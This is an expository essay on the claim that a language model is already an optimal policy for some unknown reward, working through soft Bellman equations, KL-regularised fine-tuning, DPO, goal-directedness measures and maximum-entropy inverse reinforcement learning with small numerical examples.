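# The assumption that a language model is already an optimal policy for some unknown reward

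## Text generation as a decision problem

A language model computes how probable each possible next piece of a text is. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions to collect reward. People who train language models often describe text generation in terms of reinforcement learning, calling the model a policy and each word a decision. Some also assume that the model is already an optimal policy for some reward function that nobody has written down, as Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) do in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, a paper on fine-tuning. Whether that is true, and in what sense, depends on a few equations that relate a reward to the policy that is best for it.

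### Training on the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The probability of a whole text is a product, with one factor for each token given everything before it:

p(x_1, …, x_T) = Π p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

At each position, the network's last layer outputs one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function, which *Thinking into the Future* (2026) also places at this point in its description of the standard model, converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same constant to every logit at a position does not change the probabilities.

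Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters to minimize −Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)) over a very large body of text. If the model gives the actual next token a probability of 0.5, the loss at that position is log 2, about 0.69; at a probability of 0.9 it is about 0.11. Minimizing this loss is maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. During pretraining, the preceding text always comes from the corpus and never from the model, as *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) points out. During generation, a program draws a token from the model's distribution (or takes the most likely one), appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

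A pretrained model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. After the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" it correctly produced George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. The usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further on example prompts with good responses. It uses the same loss as pretraining, but computed only on the response tokens. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, is typically ten to a hundred times smaller than in pretraining.

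### The token decision process

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how an action leads from one state to the next, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Text generation fits this scheme easily. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) already noted in passing that a model that generates text is a policy whose actions are symbols and whose states are the beginnings of sequences.

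In the token decision process, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give an example in which the state is "The color of the sky" and the action is "is", so the new state is "The color of the sky is". The next action is "blue", and the process continues until an end-of-text token or a length limit.

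Transitions in text generation are deterministic, which simplifies the problem. Each action appends a token to the text and changes nothing else, whereas a thermostat can turn on the heater but doesn't fully control how fast the room warms. Each state also contains its history, so only one path leads to it as long as the text fits in the model's context window. The probability of a response is therefore the product of its token probabilities, with no contribution from the environment.

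A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action a in each state s. For instance, π("is" | "The color of the sky") = 0.7. Any language model is a policy in this sense, whether or not anybody had a reward in mind while training it. The return of a response is the sum of its rewards, and the expected return of a policy is the average over the responses it generates:

J(π) = E[Σ r(s_t, a_t)], with the tokens drawn from π

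If a response earns 1 for ending in "blue" and 0 otherwise, and the policy ends its response in "blue" 70% of the time, the expected return is 0.7. Many textbooks multiply later rewards by a discount factor below 1. With language models the factor is usually 1; a smaller one would favor short responses.

The description lacks a reward. The vocabulary supplies the actions and the prompts supply the starting states, but the text in a corpus has no scores attached. Sun and van der Schaar centre their account on this gap. They describe pretraining and SFT as behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, in which the policy copies what the demonstrator did in each state without using a reward. Behaviour cloning has a well-known weakness. The policy is trained on the demonstrator's states, but in use it faces states produced by its own earlier actions, so one mistake can lead to unfamiliar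 states and further mistakes. In the classical bound that Sun and van der Schaar cite, the expected number of mistakes can grow with the square of the sequence length.

A coarser description, common in practice, treats the whole response y to a prompt x as a single action with a single reward r(x, y). Since the tokens of a response determine it completely, one can convert between the two descriptions by setting r(x, y) equal to the sum of the token rewards.

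### Entropy and the soft Bellman equations

Two quantities from information theory are needed here. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

Two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 0.69, a 90–10 split has 0.33, and a certain outcome has 0. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log(P(a)/Q(a))

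The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and its value depends on their order. From a 90–10 split to an even one it is 0.37, and in the other direction it is 0.51. The average loss in next-token training equals the entropy of the data, which the model cannot change, plus the KL divergence of the model from the data.

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the highest expected return. Some deterministic policy always achieves it, so there is nothing to gain from randomness. A widely used variant adds a bonus of α times the entropy at every step, where α > 0 is the temperature. With this bonus the best policy is random, and it satisfies the soft Bellman equations:

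π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α)

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α), summing over all tokens a

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′), where s′ is the text with a appended

Q(s,a) is the total still to come if the next token is a and the best policy chooses every token after it. This total includes the rewards from a onward and the entropy bonuses for the tokens after a. V(s) is the total still to come before the next token is chosen, so it also includes the entropy bonus for that token. V is zero at the end of the text, so one can compute Q and V backwards from there.

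In a two-step example with α = 1, the continuation "is blue" has a reward of 1, while "is green", "was blue" and "was green" have a reward of 0. After "is", the two Q values are 1 and 0, which gives V = log(e + 1) ≈ 1.31 and a probability of 0.73 for "blue". After "was", both Q values are 0 and V = log 2 ≈ 0.69, which comes entirely from the bonus for having two options open. At the first step, the best policy therefore produces "is" with probability 0.65. Multiplying the probabilities along each branch gives about 0.48 for "is blue" and about 0.17 for each of the other continuations.

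Exponentiating the return of each whole response and normalising gives these same probabilities. The agreement holds in general, provided transitions are deterministic. When we sum the log of the policy over the steps of a response, the intermediate V terms cancel, so α log π(y|x) equals the return minus V of the prompt.

The temperature α controls how strongly differences in Q affect the policy. V is never below the largest Q and exceeds it by at most α times the log of the vocabulary size, so V approaches the largest Q as α shrinks towards zero. The policy then concentrates on the best token. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) applies these equations to the token decision process, where the optimal policy is a softmax of Q/α, just as a language model's output is a softmax of its logits.

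### Staying close to a reference model

Fine-tuning a language model for reward alone tends to go wrong, because the scores are reliable only for text of the kind used to build them. The standard objective therefore includes a penalty for leaving the model one started from, the reference model π_ref:

maximise E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference; a smaller one leaves more room to pursue reward. The optimum has a closed form:

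π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the factor that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this formula for r and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π = π*, so π* maximizes the objective. *Soft Policy Optimization* (Cohen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is one of the papers that derive the result this way.

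Suppose the reference model gives response A a probability of 0.8 and response B a probability of 0.2, and the reward is 0 for A and 1 for B. The optimal policy gives B a probability of 0.22 when β = 10, 0.40 when β = 1, and more than 0.999 when β = 0.1. Any response with zero probability under the reference model also has zero probability under the optimal policy, as long as rewards are finite. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the optimal policy, because Z(x) cancels it.

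In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) interprets such training as Bayesian inference, with the pretrained model as the prior and human preferences as the evidence. Cohen and colleagues apply the same interpretation to programming problems, where a program scores 0 if it passes all the tests and −1 otherwise. When β is small, the optimal policy is roughly the reference model restricted to programs that pass, with their relative probabilities unchanged.

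Expanding the KL divergence shows that the KL-regularised objective with reward r equals the entropy-regularised objective with temperature β and reward r + β log π_ref, as in *From r to Q*. The same policy is therefore optimal for r when the reference model is in the KL penalty, and for r + β log π_ref when it is in the reward. A language model's reward is ambiguous unless the objective is specified.

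### Learning from preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the KL-regularised objective. It usually begins with an SFT model. People compare pairs of its responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns scores that fit their choices. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers y_1 to y_2 with probability σ(r(x,y_1) − r(x,y_2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), so people prefer a response that scores one point higher about 73% of the time. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to raise the scores, with the SFT model as π_ref. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, used about 10,000 SFT examples, comparisons on about 33,000 prompts and reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts.

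Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the closed-form solution around to express the reward through the policy that is optimal for it:

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Computing Z(x) is intractable because it requires summing over all possible responses. But Bradley–Terry preferences depend only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels, leaving β log(π/π_ref) as the implicit reward. DPO trains the language model directly so that the implicit rewards of preferred responses exceed those of rejected ones. This derivation treats a whole response as one action, while *From r to Q\** rederives the method treating each token as an action.

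At the start of DPO training, the policy is normally a copy of the reference model, here the SFT model. The ratio π/π_ref is then 1 for every response, so its logarithm and the implicit reward are 0, and the predicted preference is 50–50 for every pair. The implicit reward measures how the policy's probabilities differ from the reference model's, so equal rewards don't mean that the SFT model assigns every response the same probability. They also don't establish what reward, if any, the SFT model is optimal for.

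### Inferring the reward from behaviour

That last question belongs to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which looks for a reward that a given behaviour optimises. Ng and Russell formalised the problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). They assumed that the observed behaviour is optimal and set out to characterise all the reward functions consistent with it. A great many are, including a reward of zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour because, without an entropy bonus, it makes every policy equally good. Ng and Russell therefore added heuristics that favour rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. Maximum-entropy IRL, a later approach, instead assumes that behaviour is random in the way the soft Bellman equations prescribe. Unlike imitation by behaviour cloning, which produces a policy, IRL produces a reward that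 one can use to score responses the demonstrator never gave or to train another policy.

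## What the assumption says, and the senses of "optimal"

Wang and colleagues state their assumption twice. In prose, they write that when fine-tuning begins, "the model represents the optimal policy under some unknown reward function", and that this reward may be very different from the reward for the task people want the model to do. That sounds as if the model has picked up hidden preferences from the pretraining text that fine-tuning has to correct.

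Their formal version, Assumption 1, is much weaker. It comes from the formula for the implicit reward of a response:

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + V(s_0) − V(s_t)

Here s_0 is the prompt and s_t is the state at the end of the response. At the start of training the logarithm is zero, as in DPO. Wang and colleagues can choose the initial reward freely, and they set V to zero in every state after the prompt. This leaves only V(s_0), which depends on the prompt but not on the response. Every response to a given prompt therefore gets the same reward, whether or not it is correct, and the starting model is optimal under this reward.

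A constant reward hardly counts as a hidden preference. Both versions can still be true of the same model, because a policy can be optimal in more than one sense.

### One model and three objectives

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. Response A is correct and blunt, B is wrong but common, and C is correct and wordy. A model produces them with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

A policy is hard-optimal if it has the highest expected return, with no bonus for randomness. The expected return here is 0.2 r_A + 0.5 r_B + 0.3 r_C. If one response earned less than another, moving probability to the better one would raise the total, so the model is hard-optimal only if all three earn the same. More generally, a policy that randomises is hard-optimal only if everything it might do earns the same return. Softmax never outputs exactly zero, so a language model gives some probability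 to every string of tokens up to the length limit. It is therefore hard-optimal only if a good answer and random characters have the same return, and in that case every other policy is hard-optimal too.

Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, produces a deterministic policy and avoids this problem. But any deterministic policy is trivially hard-optimal for a reward that gives 1 for each token the policy picks and 0 for every other token.

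Soft-optimality adds α times the entropy to the return, and here a short proof covers every language model. Take any policy π that gives every token a positive probability, and define the reward as

r(s,a) = α log π(a|s)

Now apply the soft Bellman equations, starting at the end of the text, where V is zero. At the last step Q(s,a) is just α log π(a|s), so

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α) = α log Σ π(a|s) = α log 1 = 0

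V is therefore zero one step earlier too, and repeating the calculation shows that it is zero at every step back to the prompt. At each step the soft-optimal policy is exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α), which equals π(a|s). So π is soft-optimal for this reward, and the proof does not depend on where π came from. It is also the only soft-optimal policy, because any other policy p has a total of −α KL(p‖π), which is below π's total of zero.

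With α = 1, the rewards in the example are log 0.2, log 0.5 and log 0.3, or −1.61 for A, −0.69 for B and −1.20 for C. B, the wrong answer, has the highest reward because the model gives it most often. The model's expected reward is −1.03 and its entropy is 1.03, so its total is 0. A policy that always answered B would have a higher expected reward, −0.69, but its entropy would be 0, so its total would be −0.69. A policy that gave each response a third of the time would have a total of −1.17 + 1.10 = −0.07. With α = 2, all three rewards would double, so their size means little unless the temperature is specified.

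Suppose every response has the same reward c. The KL-regularised objective is then c − β KL(π‖π_ref), which is highest when π equals π_ref, for any positive β. This is the sense in which Assumption 1 is true. π_ref is optimal only because of the penalty, so if we used a different reference model, that model would be optimal for the same reward.

| Sense of "optimal" | What the policy maximises | Rewards for A, B and C that make the model optimal | Other policies optimal for these rewards |
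|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Expected reward | 0, 0, 0 | All of them |
| Soft, α = 1 | Expected reward plus entropy | −1.61, −0.69, −1.20 | None |
| KL-regularised, with the model as π_ref | Expected reward minus β times the divergence from π_ref | 0, 0, 0 | None |

The two statements by Wang and colleagues are compatible, because adding β log π_ref to the reward converts between the last two rows. With r = 0 and β = 1, the resulting rewards are −1.61, −0.69 and −1.20. So the constant reward of Assumption 1 and the "unknown" reward of the prose can describe the same model. The preference for B is in the reference model when the reward is constant, and in the reward itself when the reward is the "unknown" one.

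### The subspace of optimal pairs

Wang and colleagues illustrate their theory with a diagram that has all possible policies along one axis and all possible reward functions along another. For a fixed reward, the expected returns of the policies form a curve that peaks at the optimal policy. The peaks for all the rewards make up what they call the optimal policy–reward subspace. In their account, both SFT and DPO search within this subspace, SFT in the average direction of the demonstrations and DPO in a direction set by pairs of chosen and rejected responses. Under Assumption 1, the starting model is in this subspace.

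The subspace restricts which reward goes with which policy, but it doesn't restrict the policies, so training can pass through bad policies without leaving it. In the A/B/C example, two numbers specify a policy, since the three probabilities sum to one, and two more specify a reward, if we ignore constants. All the pairs together fill four dimensions, and the optimal pairs form a two-dimensional surface inside them. Every policy with full support (a positive probability for every response) appears on that surface, because β log(π/π_ref) is always a reward for which it is optimal. A training run would stay on the surface even if it pushed the wrong answer up to 99%, or if it reversed the sign of the loss and made the demonstrations less likely.

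### Three claims that sound alike

Talk of a model being "already optimal" can refer to at least three things:

- The model is optimal for some reward, which the proof above establishes.
- The authors of the training text were optimal for a reward that people care about, such as being correct or helpful.
- The model's probabilities are close to those of the authors.

Either of these can easily hold without the other. Suppose the authors wrote A, B and C with frequencies 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the model copied them perfectly. The model is then close to its authors, but the authors were not optimal for correctness. A soft-optimal author who earned 1 for a correct answer (A or C) and 0 for a wrong one (B) would, at α = 1, write A and C about 42% of the time each and B about 16%. A higher temperature would bring the three frequencies closer together, but B would never become the most common. Suppose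 instead that the authors wrote in these soft-optimal proportions, but training went badly and left the model at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The authors were then optimal for correctness and the model is far from them, but the model is still optimal for some reward, as it was in the first case.

The papers that use the assumption differ in how much of this they need. Wang and colleagues' derivation of the SFT loss requires only that some reward exists. It treats the demonstrations as a distribution to match, which doesn't require the demonstrators to have been skilled. Their interpretation goes further, describing SFT as modelling the reward embedded in expert demonstrations. In an appendix on a failed attempt to combine SFT with DPO, they also mention "SFT's assumption that the training data represents optimal behavior". That assumption is about the demonstrators and doesn't follow from Assumption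 1.

Rafailov and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on Q-functions, also need only the existence of a reward for which the model is optimal. They show that under mild conditions each reward in the token decision process corresponds to exactly one optimal Q-function. They conclude that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward, but immediately warn that this reward "may not be smooth or well-behaved". Their argument doesn't require the people who wrote the pretraining text to have wanted anything in particular. The connection to what people want comes later, from preference data and the Bradley–Terry assumption about how people choose.

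In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) rely on all three claims. They compute an "endogenous reward" directly from a model's logits. For a whole response, it equals α log π plus a constant for each prompt, so existence is enough to define it. Their guarantees also assume that the data came from an expert who was soft-optimal for an unknown true reward. They measure the model's distance from this expert by ε, the largest difference between the model's and the expert's log-probabilities for any token in any state. For two responses of length H, they prove that the preference probabilities from the endogenous reward differ from the true ones by at most αHε/2.

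Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so this bound is informative only when αHε/2 is below 1. For responses of 500 tokens with α = 1, ε would have to be below 0.004. The claim that the model is close to its authors would then have to hold in a very strong form, with the model's probability for each token within about 0.4% of the expert's, even for tokens that neither is likely to write.

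Li and colleagues also prove that reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward gives a better error bound than the base model's. The sense of "optimal" changes partway through this argument. The base model is already soft-optimal for its endogenous reward, so reinforcement learning with the same entropy bonus would return it unchanged. Li and colleagues instead define the new policy as the one that maximizes expected reward without the bonus, which in the A/B/C example always answers B. If the people who wrote the training text were soft-optimal for a reward people care about, B is the best answer and the new policy is an improvement. If B is a common mistake, the new policy is always wrong, whereas the base model was wrong half the time.

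They add that a second round would achieve nothing, because the new policy is already optimal for the reward one would extract from it. The base model was also optimal for its own reward in the soft sense, which includes an entropy bonus, so the first round makes a difference only because it drops that bonus.

The two senses also mix in an earlier derivation by Hao, Liu and Mou (2022), in *Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation*. (Teacher forcing is another name for next-token training on a given text.) They begin with the soft assumption that the policy is a softmax of the action values, so that the logits f can serve as those values. Then they use the ordinary Bellman equation, which belongs to hard optimality, to get the reward:

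r(s,a) = f(s,a) − max f(s′,a′)

The soft equation would subtract log Σ exp f(s′,a′) instead of the maximum. The two differ by −log of the probability of the most likely next token, so the difference is small when that probability is close to 1 and grows as it falls.

The earlier two-step example, in which only "is blue" earned a reward, shows the effect. The soft equation recovers the original rewards, including 0 for either first word. The formula of Hao and colleagues gives 1.31 − 1 = 0.31 for "is" and 0.69 − 0 = 0.69 for "was". The soft-optimal policy for these new rewards begins with "is" 56% of the time, compared with 65% for the original policy, and the hard-optimal policy always produces "is blue". The original policy matches neither, so it isn't optimal in either sense for the rewards the formula assigns. The mismatch can be fixed. Hao and colleagues note the connection to entropy-regularised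 reinforcement learning and expect their approach to extend to it.

Deriving a reward this way requires no assumptions about the people who wrote the text, and *Discovering Reward Functions for Language Models* (Hao, 2023), a master's thesis on the same method, extends it to any pretrained language model. But both works bound the error of the derived reward relative to an "underlying true reward". The thesis proves that this error is at most twice the largest error in the action values. The bound is useful only if there is a true reward behind the data and the learned values are close to the true ones. Learning accurate values is harder than learning the right probabilities, because adding 100 to every logit in one state changes that state's values by 100 but leaves the policy unchanged.

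### Models that are optimal for free

The existence claim is true of some very poor language models. Suppose an untrained neural network with random parameters has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and gives them all roughly equal probabilities. It writes gibberish, but it is soft-optimal at α = 1 for a reward of about −10.8 for every token.

A randomly filled lookup table is also soft-optimal for some reward. Someone could roll dice to choose a positive number for every possible next token after every possible text, then rescale the numbers so that they sum to one for each text. The logarithms of the rescaled numbers are one such reward.

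If we train a model on a corpus whose words are in random order, the preceding words don't help predict the next one, and the best the model can do is learn how common each word is. Its reward for a word is then the log of that word's frequency. If "the" makes up 5% of the corpus, its reward is −3.0, while the reward for a word that occurs once in a million is −13.8. Assuming "the" is the most common word, the text of a given length with the highest return is "the" repeated over and over. This reward reflects something real that the model has learned about English, but it would be odd to call it a goal.

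There is always some reward for which a language model is soft-optimal, so no experiment can count as evidence for or against that claim. Measurements can still support claims about what the reward is like or how well it matches human judgements.

Having an implicit reward is not evidence for or against a language model being aware or conscious, because the dice-rolled table has one too. Wang and colleagues suggest that because models learn implicit rewards, people may come to discuss whether language models are entities with "preset environmental awareness", and they also mention questions about consciousness.

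### The case for a trivial assumption

Someone who uses the assumption could accept all this and reply that the assumption is still useful. Mathematicians often rewrite a positive number as the exponential of its logarithm. They can do this with every positive number, so they learn nothing about a particular number by doing it, but it turns multiplication into addition. Similarly, the correspondence between rewards and policies turns a search over rewards into a search over policies, which is easier because the network already represents a policy.

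I think this reply is right as far as it goes, and DPO is the best example. It needs no separate reward model because the correspondence has no exceptions. Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards of the form β log(π/π_ref) can express every set of preferences that fits the Bradley–Terry model in the token decision process. If some of those preferences had no matching policy, DPO could not learn them. The phrase "without loss of generality" at the start of Assumption 1 is appropriate for the same reason.

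Wang and colleagues use the assumption to argue that during SFT a model's logits are Q-values, up to scale and a constant C(s) for each state, and that the logits therefore estimate future returns. This is correct, but the reward that defines those returns is computed from the same logits. Treating the logits as Q-values is therefore a change of variables and adds no information. If a model assigns high probability to false claims about chemistry, its logits also give those claims high expected returns.

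To compare one state with another, Wang and colleagues also have to assume that, for most pairs of states, C(s) differs less than the value V(s) does. This assumption could be false for a given model, and algebra can't establish whether it holds.

### A version that could be false

The claim that a model is optimal for some reward becomes informative if we limit which rewards count. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure that does this. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the amount by which a reward improves the prediction:

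MEG = max E_π[Σ (log π_α(a|s) − log(1/n))]

Here π is the system's actual policy, π_α is the soft-optimal policy for the proposed reward at temperature α, and n is the number of available actions. The maximum is over temperatures, so a system can still count as pursuing a goal even if it pursues it imperfectly. A score of zero means the reward predicts behaviour no better than random guessing.

Their running example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. The proposed reward is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting soft-optimal policy does too. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is −0.50 under that policy and −0.69 under random guessing, so the score, which is the difference, is 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. Doubling the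 reward doesn't change the score, because the best-fitting temperature doubles too.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure allows negative temperatures and avoidance is as predictable as pursuit. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative for systems that do worse than random, but for simplicity they don't.

They also tested the measure on a 4-by-10 grid with a goal, a cliff and a wind that sometimes pushes the agent towards the cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, the score fell towards zero. It also fell when they enlarged the goal region, which made the task easier, even though the agent was still optimal. Doing well on a reward is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it when many policies do well on it.

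It matters a lot which variables the reward may depend on. MacDermott and colleagues note that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the reward can depend freely on the policy's own actions. They give language models as an example, and write that measuring a model's goal-directedness with respect to its own text would not be very insightful. The reward α log π is such a reward. In many environments, letting the reward depend only on states avoids the problem. This doesn't help in the token decision process, because the state is the text, which records all the earlier actions. The reward has to depend on something less detailed than the text, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether an answer is correct. MacDermott and colleagues also mention the option of penalising complicated rewards. The log-probabilities of a large model would incur a large penalty, since writing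 them down takes as much information as the model itself.

In the A/B/C example, the measure gives a score of 0.069 if the reward can assign a separate value to each response. The best-fitting policy is then the model itself, and the score is low because the model isn't far from an even split. If the reward can depend only on correctness, A and C must have equal probabilities, the best fit is 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and the score is 0.059. If it can depend only on wordiness, the score is 0.003. Correctness therefore accounts for most of what there is to predict, but the best-fitting reward prefers wrong answers, because the model is correct half the time and an even split would be correct two-thirds of the time. With the sign that MacDermott and colleagues suggest, the score for correctness would be −0.059.

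One prompt is too few to conclude much. Across 10,000 questions, the reward α log π has a separate value for every response to every question, so it fits perfectly and predicts nothing new. A reward of 1 for each correct answer has only the temperature to adjust and must predict the model's behaviour on all 10,000 questions. Its predictions would be good for a model that usually answers correctly, and bad for a model trained on shuffled text, whose output doesn't depend on the question. The claim that a language model is close to optimal for correctness, in this sense, could therefore be false, and it surely is for many models and many kinds of question.

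The measure depends only on behaviour, so a lookup table that stored the right answer to every question would score as high as a model that worked the answers out. Even a high score applies only to the situations tested. A reward may predict behaviour well on one set of questions because it happens to correlate with whatever the system is really responding to, and then fail on another set. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that observing how behaviour changes under deliberate interventions might distinguish these cases, but leave this to future work.

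## How maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning becomes next-token prediction

A language model is soft-optimal for some reward however its probabilities came about. Several papers prove a more specific result, that next-token training solves a problem from inverse reinforcement learning. Their proofs build on a method for predicting taxi drivers' routes.

### Matching features with as much entropy as possible

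Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that a driver's reward for a route is a weighted sum of the route's features, such as miles of interstate or number of hard left turns:

reward(ζ) = θ · f(ζ)

Here ζ is the route, f(ζ) lists its feature counts, and θ holds the unknown weights. If a policy's average feature counts equal the driver's, the policy earns the same average reward as the driver whatever the weights are, because the reward is linear in the features. Matching the feature counts is therefore a sensible goal, but many policies achieve it. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the most entropy, reasoning that any other would show preferences the features don't justify.

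Of the three responses from before, A is correct and blunt, B is wrong, and C is correct and wordy. Human writers produce them with frequencies 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the only feature is correctness. The writers are correct half the time, so a policy matches them if it gives B a probability of 0.5 and divides the rest between A and C in any way. A policy that never writes A has an entropy of 0.69, the writers' frequencies have an entropy of 1.03, and an even split between A and C has the maximum, 1.04. The method therefore picks 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The writers' preference for C over A is lost because wordiness isn't one of the features.

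To find this distribution in general, we maximise −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ) subject to two constraints: the average features must match, and the probabilities must sum to one. With a multiplier θ for the first constraint (one number per feature) and λ for the second, setting the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero gives

−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ · f(ζ) + λ = 0

and therefore

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to one. The multipliers started out as a device for enforcing the constraint and have turned into the weights of a reward. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a route e times as likely. This is the soft-optimal policy at temperature 1.

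It remains to find θ. Substituting the exponential form back into the problem leaves a function of θ alone, called the dual, which has to be as small as possible:

g(θ) = log Z(θ) − θ · f̃

Here f̃ is the average feature count in the demonstrations. The log-probability of one demonstrated route is θ · f(ζ) − log Z(θ), so the dual g(θ) is minus the average log-probability of the demonstrations, and minimising it is maximum likelihood estimation. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is f̃ minus the model's expected feature counts, so it is zero exactly when the two match. In the example, the fitted weight on correctness is −0.69, and the average log-probability of the demonstrated responses is −1.04, which is minus the maximum entropy. A weight of zero would give each response a probability of 1/3 and an average log-probability of −1.10.

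Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, but the reward had only 22 features, describing the type, speed and number of lanes of the roads and the turns between them. On 7,403 held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for a model that chose the fastest route. A model with only 22 weights to account for thousands of trips could easily have predicted badly, so its success is some evidence that the drivers were trading off things like those 22 features.

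Language modelling is the other extreme if every combination of a text so far and a next token has its own feature, which is 1 if the response contains that step and 0 otherwise. Matching all of these features means matching the authors' probability for every next token after every text they might have written. Only one policy does that on the texts the authors can produce, so maximizing entropy doesn't change the result there. The dual is still maximum likelihood, now over all policies, which is next-token training. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are features and shares them between texts, so it only approximates this policy.

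In the A/B/C example, adding wordiness as a second feature is enough to reproduce the authors' frequencies exactly. A reward this flexible fits any authors, including ones with no goals, so we can no longer infer from a good fit what the authors were trading off.

### Why deterministic text simplifies the entropy

Maximising the entropy of whole paths favours actions with random outcomes, even when there is no other reason to choose them. Suppose a driver has two streets to choose from and no reason to prefer either. The first always leads to the same place. On the second, a random road closure diverts the driver to one of two places with equal probability. The distribution with the most entropy gives each of the three possible paths a probability of one third, so the driver takes the second street two-thirds of the time. This happens because the entropy of the path includes the randomness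 of the road closure, which the driver does not control.

Ziebart and colleagues avoided this in 2008 by weighting each path by the probability of its random outcomes, which makes the two streets equally likely. But their formula is an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour, and it still makes a risky choice more likely than a safe one with the same average reward. If the first street always leads to a reward of 1 and the second leads to 0 or 2 with equal probability, the formula predicts that the driver takes the second street 61% of the time.

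Ziebart's later version (2010) counts only the entropy of the actions, each given what the agent knew when choosing it. This is the causal entropy, and it makes the two streets equally likely in both examples. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how the two quantities are related:

entropy of the path = entropy of the state transitions + causal entropy

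When each action determines the next state, the transitions have zero entropy and the two methods are the same. (The prompt may still be random, but its entropy doesn't depend on the policy.) The token decision process is deterministic in this way, so the 2008 formula applies unchanged.

This holds only while the model writes all the text after the prompt. User replies and web search results are random inputs to the model. The causal version covers these cases too. The training loss then includes the model's own tokens and leaves out the user's, as SFT usually does.

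### Writing the reward through Q

With arbitrary rewards, a common way to write maximum-entropy IRL is as a contest between a reward and a policy:

max over r, min over π: E_E[Σ r] − E_π[Σ r] − H(π) − ψ(r)

E_E is an average over the demonstrators' behaviour, and E_π is an average over the policy's. H(π) is the policy's causal entropy, and ψ is an optional penalty on the reward. For a fixed reward, the soft-optimal policy minimises the objective. The outer step then changes the reward to favour the demonstrators over that policy. Solving the problem directly requires a full round of reinforcement learning for every change to the reward.

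Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, got rid of the inner round by searching over Q-functions instead of rewards. The soft Bellman equations can be solved for the reward:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s′), with V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a)

Each reward corresponds to exactly one such Q, and vice versa, so searching over Q covers every reward. The best policy for a given Q is its softmax, so there is no inner reinforcement learning problem left to solve.

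Now apply this to text, with no discounting and no penalty ψ. The soft-optimal policy's expected reward plus entropy is V(s_0), the value of the prompt. For one demonstrated response of T tokens, the objective is therefore the demonstrator's return minus V(s_0):

Σ [Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_(t+1))] − V(s_0), with t running from 0 to T − 1

This is the cancellation of intermediate values from the soft Bellman equations again. Each V(s_(t+1)) moves to the following step, V(s_0) goes with the first step, and V(s_T) is zero, so the objective becomes

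Σ [Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t)] = Σ log π(a_t | s_t)

which is the log-likelihood of the response.

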